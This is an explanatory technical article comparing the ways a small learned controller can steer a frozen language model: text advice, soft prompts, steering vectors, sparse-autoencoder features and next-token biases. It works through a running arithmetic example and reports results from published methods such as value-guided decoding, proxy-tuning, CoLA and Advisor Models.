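# Choosing the control interface for learned policies acting on language models

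## What a learned controller does and where it can act

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers usually change its behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. They can instead leave the weights unchanged and train a second, smaller network to intervene while the large model runs. The smaller network is the controller, the large one is the base model, and the set of interventions the controller can make is its control interface. A controller can write instructions for the base model in plain English, feed it vectors in place of words, add vectors to the numbers it computes internally, strengthen or weaken labelled features inside it, or choose its next word.

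The reasons for working this way are mostly practical. Companies sell many of the strongest models as a service, so customers can send and receive text but have no access to the weights. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start from this restriction in *How to Train Your Advisor*. Even when the weights are available, one frozen model can serve many tasks, each with its own small add-on, which avoids storing a retrained copy for each task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) stress this saving in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

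Controllers described as small vary in size. The controller in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) is a two-layer network. Together with a helper network used in training, it is 3.3 per cent of the size of its base model. Asawa and colleagues use language models as controllers, one with 7 billion parameters.

### The control problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of worked examples. At each decision, the controller receives a state s, which is whatever it can observe at that moment, and selects an action a, which here is one intervention on the base model. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one complete run of the base model on a task, after which a scoring rule returns a reward r. Training adjusts the controller to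 raise the average reward. The base model's weights never change, so the base model is part of the controller's environment.

In one arithmetic word problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and the model must find how many are left. Suppose that the base model, without a controller, often writes "4 × 12 = 48" and stops there. The reward is 1 if the final number is 18 and 0 otherwise. Cho and colleagues use the same exact numerical match on GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems. Because the rule checks only the last number, muddled reasoning that happens to end in 18 scores 1, while a clean derivation with a slip in its last line scores 0. A controller that acted two hundred times during the solution gets one number to learn from, with no indication of which actions helped.

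The state depends on the interface. A controller that writes prompts may need only the problem, while one that works inside the network can observe activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. It will usually observe only some of them, so the "state" is often a partial view that researchers treat as complete because this works tolerably well.

### One pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in the way that best suits this subject, because it centres on the one place that every layer shares. The numbers below are for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the open models that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind released in *Gemma 2* (2024).

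Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B has 256,128 of them. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 2,304 numbers that starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each of the model's 26 layers then reads from the stream and adds to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added. Adding a vector from outside is therefore a natural way for a controller to intervene, because later layers read that vector the same way they read an earlier layer's output.

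After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, z(v), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(v) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

The model samples a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes.

### Five places to intervene

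The earliest point of entry is the text, before any computation starts. The controller writes a string a, software joins it to the problem x, and the base model produces its answer y from the two together:

y ~ P(y | [a; x])

In the baker example, one action might be the sentence "Find how many rolls there were, then subtract the ones sold." This doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Once the lookup is done, the problem has become a matrix X of embeddings, with one row per token. A soft prompt is a matrix P of extra rows, of the same width, that goes in front of it:

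[P; X]

Lester and colleagues explain that this removes the restriction that every row of a prompt must come from the model's embedding table, so the rows of P can hold any numbers. A soft prompt of 20 rows for the baker's problem is a block of 46,080 numbers, which need not correspond to any English sentence.

Within the layers, the controller can add a steering vector v to the residual stream x at some layer and position:

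x′ = x + c·v

The coefficient c sets the strength. Here the controller could wait until the base model has written "48" and then add a direction that makes further calculation more likely than stopping.

The fourth interface performs the same addition but draws its directions from a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks each residual-stream vector into a small number of components. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published a large free collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Writing E for the encoder matrix and D for the decoder matrix, an SAE computes

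f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + b′

The encoder turns the 2,304 numbers of x into a much longer list f(x), with 16,384 entries in the smallest version, one per feature. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, so most entries are zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up its columns, each weighted by the matching entry of f(x). Training minimises

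‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

which is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a charge λ for every feature in use. The charge pushes the SAE to account for each vector with few features, and features found in this way are often active on text with a recognisable theme. Training involves no themes or labels. People, or other language models, attach the labels afterwards by looking at the text on which a feature is active, and the labels can be wrong.

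Each column dᵢ of the decoder is a direction in the residual stream, so the controller amplifies feature i by adding that column:

x′ = x + c·dᵢ

A negative c suppresses it. Lieberum and colleagues fixed the length of every column at 1 during training, so the size of c is the length of the vector added. On the baker's problem, just after the base model has written "48", the controller might pick feature 7708, which Cho and colleagues list under the label "mathematical operations and expressions in various forms". The encoder is used to observe which features were already active, not to add the vector.

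The last opportunity comes at the exit, where the controller can add a bias δ to the logits before the softmax:

z′(v) = z(v) + δ(v)

Picking the token directly is the limiting case of adding a bias to its logit, with the bias made unbounded. Suppose that only two tokens can follow "48", a full stop with logit 3 and a minus sign with logit 2. The softmax gives the minus sign a probability of 27 per cent. Adding a bias of 1.5 to its logit raises that to 62 per cent, so the calculation probably continues. A bias of this size is realistic. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) got their best results at 1.5 when they controlled the reading level of text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

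### The action spaces in numbers

The table gives the sizes for Gemma 2 2B with one of the 16,384-feature SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on the residual stream of every layer. They trained these SAEs on the model before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Researchers also apply them to the instruction-tuned version, and Cho and colleagues report that this loses little accuracy. Both kinds of prompt are assumed to be 20 tokens long.

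| Interface | One action | Size of the action space | How often the controller typically acts | Access needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A string of 20 tokens | 256,128²⁰, about 10¹⁰⁸ strings | Once per problem | Text API |
| Soft prompt | 20 vectors | 46,080 real numbers | Once per task or per problem | Input embeddings |
| Steering vector | One vector at one layer | 2,304 real numbers | Once per task, per problem or per token | Activations |
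| SAE feature | One feature at one layer | 16,384 options, for a given strength | Every token | Activations, and an SAE for that layer |
| Next token | One token, or a bias on all tokens | 256,128 options, or 256,128 real numbers | Every token | Logits |

These sizes alone are a poor guide to difficulty. The text prompt has by far the longest list of single actions, but a controller that is a language model starts with nearly all of its probability on sensible sentences and never explores the rest. The SAE has a short list, but the controller picks from it at every token, which gives 16,384²⁰⁰ (about 10⁸⁴³) possible sequences of interventions over a 200-token answer.

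The access column also covers only the access needed to apply an action, and training can require more. Lester and colleagues learn their soft prompts by backpropagation, which works back through the whole frozen model to calculate gradients, or how the error depends on each number in the prompt. Someone who can insert embeddings but cannot obtain these gradients needs a different training method.

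### Fixed, per-input and per-token control

Papers use "steering" and "control" for three arrangements that differ in what the training produces. A fixed intervention is a single action chosen once and applied to every input, such as the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues, which use one matrix per task. In per-input control, a policy π(a | x) chooses an action after receiving the problem, as does the model that Asawa and colleagues train to write advice. In per-token control, a policy π(aₜ | sₜ) chooses a new action at each generated token t, based on what the base model has produced so far, as in Control Reinforcement Learning.

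A fixed steering vector that encourages further calculation would help with the baker's problem, but it would also act on one-step problems, where an extra operation can spoil a correct answer. A per-input controller could leave one-step problems unsteered, and a per-token controller could also delay steering until "48" appears in the text.

These arrangements are easy to confuse because an intervention can take effect far more often than anyone chooses it. A constant steering vector changes every token of every answer, but the vector itself stays the same. The logit method of An and colleagues is a subtler case. It favours different tokens at each step because it applies only to those that the base model already ranks highly, but its scores come from a table of word statistics that they compile in advance. The method has no learned controller, which they present as an advantage.

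Training by reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the result is a policy. Asawa and colleagues cite PRewrite, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt-writing model and then produces one prompt for a whole class of problems. One intermediate case is in their own experiments with software-writing agents, where the controller gives new advice after every five steps of the agent's work.

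A constant action is technically a policy, but it ignores the state, so only per-input and per-token control are policies in the full sense. A paper that compares two interfaces may therefore also be comparing an adaptive method with a fixed one. If a per-token SAE controller beats a constant steering vector, the gain may come entirely from its timing, not from the SAE features.

### Training the controller

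Policy-gradient methods learn directly from the rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard estimate of the direction in which to move the policy's parameters:

g = average over steps of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

The gradient term points towards parameters that make the action aₜ more probable. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. If the baker's problem is normally solved correctly one time in four, a success has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure −0.25, so training strengthens the actions in successful rollouts and weakens the others. The formula requires the controller's own probabilities and a score, but no gradients from the base model, so it works through a text API. It also covers continuous actions such as steering vectors. The controller outputs the mean of a bell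 curve and samples around it, as in Schulman and colleagues' work with simulated robots.

Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a brake. The rollouts come from the policy as it was before the update, and a large step can ruin it. PPO therefore removes any benefit from pushing the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, this version averaged 0.82 and the version without any brake −0.39. PPO also normally trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and instead runs the same problem several times:

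A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts reach 18, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the controller learns nothing from the problem. GRPO saves memory, but it often runs with far more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question. Both methods commonly include a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the policy near its starting point. In most published work the policy is the language model itself, but with a learned controller the same update changes only the controller.

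### Four criteria

The choice among the five interfaces depends on four properties. Expressivity is the range of base-model behaviours the interface can produce under some setting, whether or not training finds that setting. Sample efficiency is how much the controller improves from a given number of rollouts or labelled examples. Exposure to reward hacking is how easily the controller can raise its proxy reward, the measured score it trains on, by exploiting errors in that score instead of doing the task better. Auditability is how much a person can learn about the controller's effect on the base model from the intervention log, which records what the controller did at each step.

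## Controlling the next token

Every intervention on a language model eventually changes which tokens are chosen, so the most direct form of control is to choose the tokens. A controller that can add an unbounded bias to any logit can produce any text the vocabulary can spell, even text the base model would almost never generate. It needs the base model's next-token probabilities and a way to change them, but no activations, gradients or sparse autoencoder. If the controller picks tokens outright, the answer is also a readable log of its actions. If it only shifts probabilities, its actions are harder to see in the answer, though software can record each shift beside the token that followed.

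### One action per token

Text generation fits the framework of reinforcement learning with little adjustment. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the first state as the prompt and every later state as the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. An action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it simply appends that token to the text. In most applications, the reward is zero until the text ends.

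A policy that maximises this reward and nothing else can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is the KL penalty, here measured from the base model. Writing p for the base model's next-token distribution, π for the controlled one and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r − β Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ)) ]

KL(π ‖ p) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a) / p(a))

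### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Let Q(s, a) be the best achievable total, reward minus later penalties, after appending token a to text s. At state s the controller should then maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − β ln(π(a | s) / p(a | s)) ]

Now define a candidate policy, with Z(s) as the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

π*(a | s) = p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

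Solving this definition for Q and substituting the result turns the expression to be maximised into

β ln Z(s) − β KL(π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and β ln Z(s) is the value of state s.

The remaining problem is to find Q, which seems to require knowing the optimal policy already. Deterministic transitions remove the difficulty. The value of appending a token is simply the value of the longer text, and working backwards from the final reward gives

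exp(Q(s, a)/β) = average of exp(r/β) over the base model's own completions after a

A developer can estimate Q for a token a by letting the frozen base model finish the text many times after a and scoring the results. If the reward is 0 or 1 and q is the base model's chance of success after a, the average of exp(reward/β) is 1 − q + q·exp(1/β).

In the baker's problem (4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold, 18 left), suppose the base model has just written "48" and three tokens can follow. With β = 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

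| Next token | Base probability | Chance of reaching 18 | exp(Q/β) | Base probability × exp(Q/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Minus sign | 0.30 | 0.80 | 6.11 | 1.83 | 0.58 |
| "rolls" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.56 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The minus sign becomes the most likely token. Its Q is about 0.91, higher than the 0.80 chance of success, because the controller can also improve later tokens. Applying the rule at every remaining step raises the chance of a correct answer from 34 to 79 per cent. A weaker penalty would raise it further, but even as β approaches zero, the full stop keeps a probability of 18 per cent because some correct solutions end the sentence there and subtract in the next one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the general result that the optimal token probabilities multiply to give each complete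 answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), so the controller reweights answers that the base model could already give.

Taking logarithms shows that the solution can be applied by adding a bias of Q(s, a)/β to each logit. In the example, this raises the minus sign's logit by 1.3 relative to the full stop's.

### Guiding a large model with a small one

In value-guided decoding, a small network learns to predict these biases. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) popularised a version that estimates q, the expected reward if the base model continues unaided, and weights each token by exp(q/β). This is close to the optimal rule but not the same, as Zhou and colleagues show with two branches. One always gives a reward of 0.1, while the other gives a reward of 1 for 5 per cent of the base model's completions and 0 for the rest. If the base model splits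 evenly between them and β is 0.1, the older rule picks the first branch 62 per cent of the time. The optimal rule picks the second more than 99 per cent of the time, because continued steering can make the rare good completion common.

To train their value model, Zhou and colleagues let the current controlled policy write up to a random point, have the base model finish alone, and record whether the answer is right. The value model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, learns to predict that result from every prefix after the switch. They then repeat the process with the improved policy, so that the training texts resemble those the controller will meet in use. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1 to 78.4 per cent. The older rule reached 77.8 per cent, so the method's better theoretical basis added little accuracy, but the new method stayed closer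 to the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.65 against 6.39. A value model of the same size also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent on harder competition problems.

Dividing by a small β magnifies errors in the value estimates. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, bound this effect for weights of the form exp(q/β). At β = 0.1, errors of up to 0.1 in q can shift up to 46 per cent of the probability. They instead propose deleting every token whose q is below a threshold c and leaving the others in their original proportions, so that an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With c = 0.2, the baker's full stop is deleted and the minus sign gets 75 per cent.

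Einbinder and colleagues apply their method to safety, with a reward of 1 for a harmless answer. The threshold also limits needless interference. If the base model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each prompt safely, a threshold of 0.3 disturbs at most 4.8 per cent of the answers that would have been safe anyway. This guarantee assumes exact values, so with learned values they have to recalibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe answers.

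A small language model can also supply the bias directly. Proxy-tuning, a 2024 method, takes a small model before and after training and adds the difference between their logits to those of a large model:

z′(v) = z_large(v) + λ [ z_small, trained(v) − z_small, untrained(v) ]

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reasoning. It adds the logit shift from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, to a 32-billion-parameter model without that training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 68.6 to 80.7 per cent, close to the 81.3 per cent that the larger model reached when it was trained by reinforcement learning itself. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, the shift recovered less of the gain from reinforcement learning, raising the score from 3.3 to 18.3, compared with 27.6 for the retrained model. The method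 also used a fairly large guide. The shift from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised MATH500 accuracy only to 73.7 per cent, although a mismatch in prompts probably lowered that result.

*Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) removes the subtraction and trains the small model while it is attached to the frozen one. The two models' logits are added to generate an answer, and GRPO updates the small model using the answer's score. If training reaches the optimum, the small model's log-probabilities equal Q/β, so this is another way to learn the same bias. Attaching a trained 1-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 24.7 to 33.3 per cent. Attaching the same small model untrained gave 25.5 per cent, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain.

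Most of these methods require the two models to share a vocabulary, since otherwise their logits do not correspond to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting both models' predictions to bytes. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to improve Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer. But in *To Intervene or Not* (2026), a method that uses a guide model only when the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain did worse than the base model alone for some combinations of models and tasks.

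### Steering with a table of word statistics

An and colleagues don't use a learned controller. They build their table by comparing how often each token occurs in text with the desired property and in other text, then dividing the difference by its standard error to get the token's score. At each step, they add a bias of 1.5 to the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the base model's 100 most probable.

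The results on style are strong. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles for one of three reading levels, a judging model recognised the intended level in 84.5 per cent of cases, against 37.1 per cent when a prompt requested it. Three human readers agreed with the intended level in 63 to 78 per cent of cases across the levels. Control of politeness reached 77.2 per cent, against 56.7 per cent for prompting, but the text became less fluent by the usual measure. The control clearly comes from the scores in the table, because accuracy on elementary text fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent when An and colleagues used the table for a different level.

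Prompting was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the Llama models had no instruction tuning. Style control also suits word statistics, since reading level depends heavily on vocabulary. A table with one score per token cannot represent whether a minus sign should follow "48", because that depends on the problem. The case for doing without a learned controller therefore holds for reading level and politeness but has little bearing on arithmetic.

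### The difference from fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning on a model's own weights also produces a policy over tokens. The states, the actions and (with a KL penalty) the optimal policy are the same as above, but the policy is stored in the large model's weights instead of a separate network.

A separate network has some practical advantages, but it has to run at every token. Zhou and colleagues can change β after training because their value model predicts rewards and they use β only to compute the weights. Kim and colleagues moved a module trained beside a 3-billion-parameter model to one with 14 billion, which raised the larger model's average from 51.1 to 53.6 per cent without further training. In their tests, running the module increased the time per token by 58 per cent, or by 6 per cent with a technique that lets the models draft and check several tokens together.

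The evidence on which route gives better answers is mixed. Fine-tuning won most of the comparisons in RAST, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Their module averaged 33.3 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, while training all the weights of the same model with GRPO averaged 25.4. They sampled answers with some randomness, which hurt the fine-tuned model more, but their module also led on MATH500 without randomness, by 49.2 to 42.4.

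Zhou and colleagues add a case where fine-tuning fails. The task is to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training on such paths teaches a model to pick the first step at random, which is right one time in five if the graph has five arms. Standard policy-gradient training never improved on that rate. Value-guided decoding solved the task almost perfectly, probably because it doesn't require the model to unlearn picking the first step at random.

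*Proxy OPD* (2026) combines the two routes by first exploring with a small model, as in proxy-tuning, and then training the resulting shift into the large model's weights.

### Many decisions and one score

The main objection to this interface is that it is hard to learn from rewards. The controller chooses from the whole vocabulary at every step, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models, but receives only one score for the entire sequence of choices. If a 200-token solution succeeded because of the minus sign after "48", a plain policy-gradient update also reinforces the other 199 tokens. Only averaging over many rollouts can show which token caused the success.

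Controlling the next token is easier than the size of the vocabulary suggests, because a trained language model gives few tokens a substantial probability at any point. Ouyang and colleagues took solutions from models trained by reinforcement learning and fed them, one token at a time, to the same models from before that training. More than 95 per cent of the tokens were already the earlier model's first choice. The differences were concentrated at points where the solution contained a check, backtracked or switched to another approach. A good controller therefore has perhaps ten real decisions to make in a 200-token answer, but it also has to identify where they occur.

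Shrinking the list of actions does not by itself make training stable. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that picks a temperature from a short list at each step, rather than selecting a token. The temperature makes the base model's own choice more or less random. The trained controller beat the best fixed setting by up to 10.2 per cent on competition mathematics. However, Su and colleagues could not get stable training until they dropped the problems with the sparsest and noisiest rewards and ignored every token to which the base model gave a probability above 0.95. With so few actions available, the instability must come largely from the number of steps and the single delayed reward.

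### CoLA's 64 latent actions

In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the vocabulary with a set of 64 actions for the controller. Their system, CoLA, derives these actions from ordinary text, so no one defines them in advance. It uses a technique from research on learning from video, where the data show what happened but not the actions that caused it.

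Two of CoLA's three parts are an inverse dynamics model and a world model. The inverse dynamics model, with 1 billion parameters, takes the text so far and the token that actually came next, and assigns that step one of 64 codes. The world model, which is Llama 3.1 8B with a small added module, predicts the token from the earlier text and the code. Jia and colleagues train the inverse dynamics model and the added module together on 200 billion tokens, which encourages the code to capture information about the next token that the earlier text doesn't provide. Some codes end up with a recognisable theme, such as programming languages.

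The inverse dynamics model needs the next token as input, so it can't be used to generate new text. The third part, a policy with 2 billion parameters, therefore learns to choose a code using only the earlier text. It first learns to imitate the inverse dynamics model and is then trained with reinforcement learning while the world model stays fixed. To generate a token, the policy samples a code and the world model outputs the most likely token given that code.

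Knowing the right code cuts the average prediction loss from 1.77 to 0.45, roughly the difference between choosing among six equally likely tokens and choosing among one or two. Choosing codes at random produced text with more varied meanings than ordinary sampling from Llama, which should help a controller to explore. In a number puzzle with a reward for laying out the answer correctly, CoLA learned the layout in about 10 training steps, compared with 20 for the ordinary model, but both then stalled at 10 to 15 per cent correct answers. When Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences with no KL penalty, the ordinary model degenerated into stock phrases, while CoLA kept answering the questions.

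CoLA scores 42.4 on MATH500, against 38.2 for the ordinary model. Most of that lead came before reinforcement learning. For harder tasks, Jia and colleagues first fine-tune the Llama weights inside the world model. After this stage CoLA scores 41.0, against 36.0 for a conventionally fine-tuned Llama. Reinforcement learning over the 64 actions adds 1.4 points. With a tree search over codes, CoLA reaches 68.2, but the search relies on a 72-billion-parameter reward model to judge candidate solutions, and the ordinary model reaches 63.2 with a similar search.

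The results for latent actions are somewhat better on multi-step tasks in simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, reinforcement learning raised CoLA's score on unfamiliar tasks from 20.4 to 21.8 but lowered the ordinary model's from 17.5 to 15.6. In ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, both models gained 3.7 points on unfamiliar tasks. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach to models that also process images.

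CoLA still takes one action per token, so the controller makes as many decisions as before and gets one score for all of them. It also loses much of the appeal of intervening at the output. The world model always picks the most likely token for a given code, so at most 64 different tokens can follow any text. Building CoLA requires the base model's weights and 200 billion tokens of training before the controller receives any reward. On the harder tasks, the base model does not stay frozen.

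## Writing text prompts

A controller that writes text needs less access to the base model than any other kind. Asawa and colleagues train one, which they call an advisor, by sending its text to a commercial model and scoring the replies. They can train and use it without the model's weights, activations or token probabilities.

Text is also a powerful action because developers have already trained the base model to follow instructions. In the baker's problem (4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold), a controller that picks tokens has to step in just after "48". A controller that writes prompts can put "subtract the rolls sold" in front of the problem and leave the timing to the base model. This controller makes one decision per answer instead of two hundred, although that decision is itself a string of tokens.

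Text prompts can also be useful after training. Different models accept the same English, so advice that helps a cheap model may also help an expensive one from another company. Anyone can read the sentences in the intervention log, though they don't always explain why the answer improved.

### How Advisor Models works

Advisor Models, the method of Asawa and colleagues, trains a controller to write advice for a base model. The controller reads a problem and writes advice, the base model answers the problem with this advice in its prompt, and a scoring rule turns the answer into a reward. GRPO compares several pieces of advice for the same problem and updates the controller, giving every token in a piece of advice the same advantage.

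The reward is a noisy measure of how good the advice is. If a good hint gives the base model an 80 per cent chance of solving the baker's problem, one answer in five is still wrong, and training on that answer makes the controller less likely to give the hint. Averaging the scores of N answers to the same hint would cut the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.4/√N. Asawa and colleagues considered this but couldn't afford it, because it multiplies the calls to the base model by N. Training already takes 32,000 calls, with 200 problems, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice per problem on each pass. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with one of the strongest commercial models, so they train with cheaper models and move the controller to stronger ones afterwards.

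For the hardest task, the base model first attempts the problem alone, then the controller comments on the attempt and the base model revises it. Reviewing an attempt is easier than advising without one, but the extra attempt doubles the number of calls to the base model at inference time.

### Gains over fixed prompts

Three of the tasks require specialised knowledge or habits: calculating tax from the official instructions, translating the little-documented Kalamang language into English, and fixing software bugs in fewer steps. The table compares the trained controller with an untrained one and with GEPA, which searches for a single fixed prompt. Translation scores use chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

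| Task | Base model | No advice | Untrained controller | GEPA | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, per cent correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Bugs, per cent fixed (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 (19.1) | 52.6 (13.7) | Not run | 61.2 (14.4) |

The untrained controller's bad advice lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks, so adding a second model doesn't explain the gains.

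Controllers trained with these cheaper models also helped stronger models. GPT-5.2's tax accuracy rose from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, although the test set contained only 25 profiles. Gemini 3 Pro took 26.3 steps per bug instead of 31.7, a cut of 17 per cent. (The abstract gives 24.6 per cent, which matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) GPT-5 improved only from 46.2 to 47.8 on Kalamang, probably because it already had most of the knowledge the controller had gained. The controller trained with GPT-4o mini also helped a model from another company, raising Claude 4.5 Haiku's Kalamang score from 40.2 to 45.1.

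The controller had its largest advantage over fixed prompts when users had hidden preferences. In one experiment, the base model wrote reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length that the prompt didn't mention. The controller had to learn these lengths from the rewards. One user, Matei, wanted ten words. Before training, the controller recommended 500 to 600 words for his review of *Frankenstein*, and after training it recommended 8 to 10. The average reward reached 0.94 out of 1, while the fixed-prompt methods did barely better than giving no advice. The controller's instructions mentioned length, and without that hint it needed 20 passes through the data instead of five to reach the same score.

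Asawa and colleagues report that training the controller brought no significant gain on the competition problems of MATH500, which they attribute to the base model already containing any knowledge the controller could learn. They also report that when the base model's weights are available, training it directly with reinforcement learning works better than using a controller. Direct training raised the Kalamang score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.2 to 42.4, while a 3-billion-parameter controller raised it to 39.0, about 70 per cent of that gain.

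### Advice that changes nothing

In a later test with newer models, trained controllers had a smaller lead over fixed prompts. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter controllers directly with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. The controllers trained with GRPO, as in Advisor Models, raised Gemini's score from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent and Claude's from 54.9 to 58.9. Fixed prompts from GEPA reached 59.4 and 58.0.

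They argue that a single reward per task is a poor guide to which advice needs to change. In their example, an agent searches for flights competently but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. A critic that reviews the failed attempt might propose better advice for the booking and more detailed advice for the search. Both proposals are sensible, but the second changes nothing, because the agent already searches well. Training on that proposal can still alter the controller's advice in other situations, since the same weights produce all its advice.

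AdviSD therefore filters the critic's corrections. The controller calculates how probable the agent's recorded response y was with the original advice and without it:

c = (1/T) Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | history, advice, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | history, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

T is the number of tokens in the response. If c is close to zero, the advice probably had little to do with what the agent did, and the method drops the correction. The method normally keeps a correction only if the size of c exceeds 95 per cent of the values produced by advice borrowed from unrelated tasks. This cut-off does not apply when the controller chose to give no advice, because c is then always zero.

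With this filter, the scores rose to 67.8 per cent for Gemini and 63.1 per cent for Claude. Keeping the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9 and 60.6 per cent, so the choice of corrections matters. The measure is indirect because it uses the controller's predictions of the response rather than the agent's own probabilities, which the API may not provide. Controllers trained with one of the two models and then used to advise the other scored lower than those trained with the model they advised.

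### Other learned prompt writers

The idea of a small model that prompts a large one is older than Advisor Models. *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Matryoshka Pilot*, trains a controller to break a problem into parts, draft a plan or summarise a user's history. The controller first learns to imitate guidance written by GPT-4, a stage that Advisor Models omits. The base model then tries many pieces of guidance, and training makes the controller favour those that led to success. On average, reasoning accuracy improved by 3.2 per cent, planning success by 7.5 per cent and personalisation accuracy by 5.8 per cent.

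*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that manages other models rather than only advising them. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, plans up to five steps of work for a pool that includes GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each step it writes an instruction, picks a model and decides whether that model receives the earlier results. It scored 87.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 84.8 per cent for the best single model in the pool.

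Most of that gain seems to come from choosing and combining models. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without written instructions, so every model received only "Solve the user question". Under a tight limit on output length, accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3 to 58.6 per cent, but the loss on three other benchmarks was under one point. With GPT-5 as the only available worker, the Conductor averaged 69.8 on three benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 alone and 72.9 for the Conductor with the full pool.

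Larger controllers write better instructions. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same models as the larger one but wrote worse instructions. In one case, the user had asked for only a final answer, with no working shown. The small Conductor passed that request on to the first model in the chain, so the next model had no reasoning to check.

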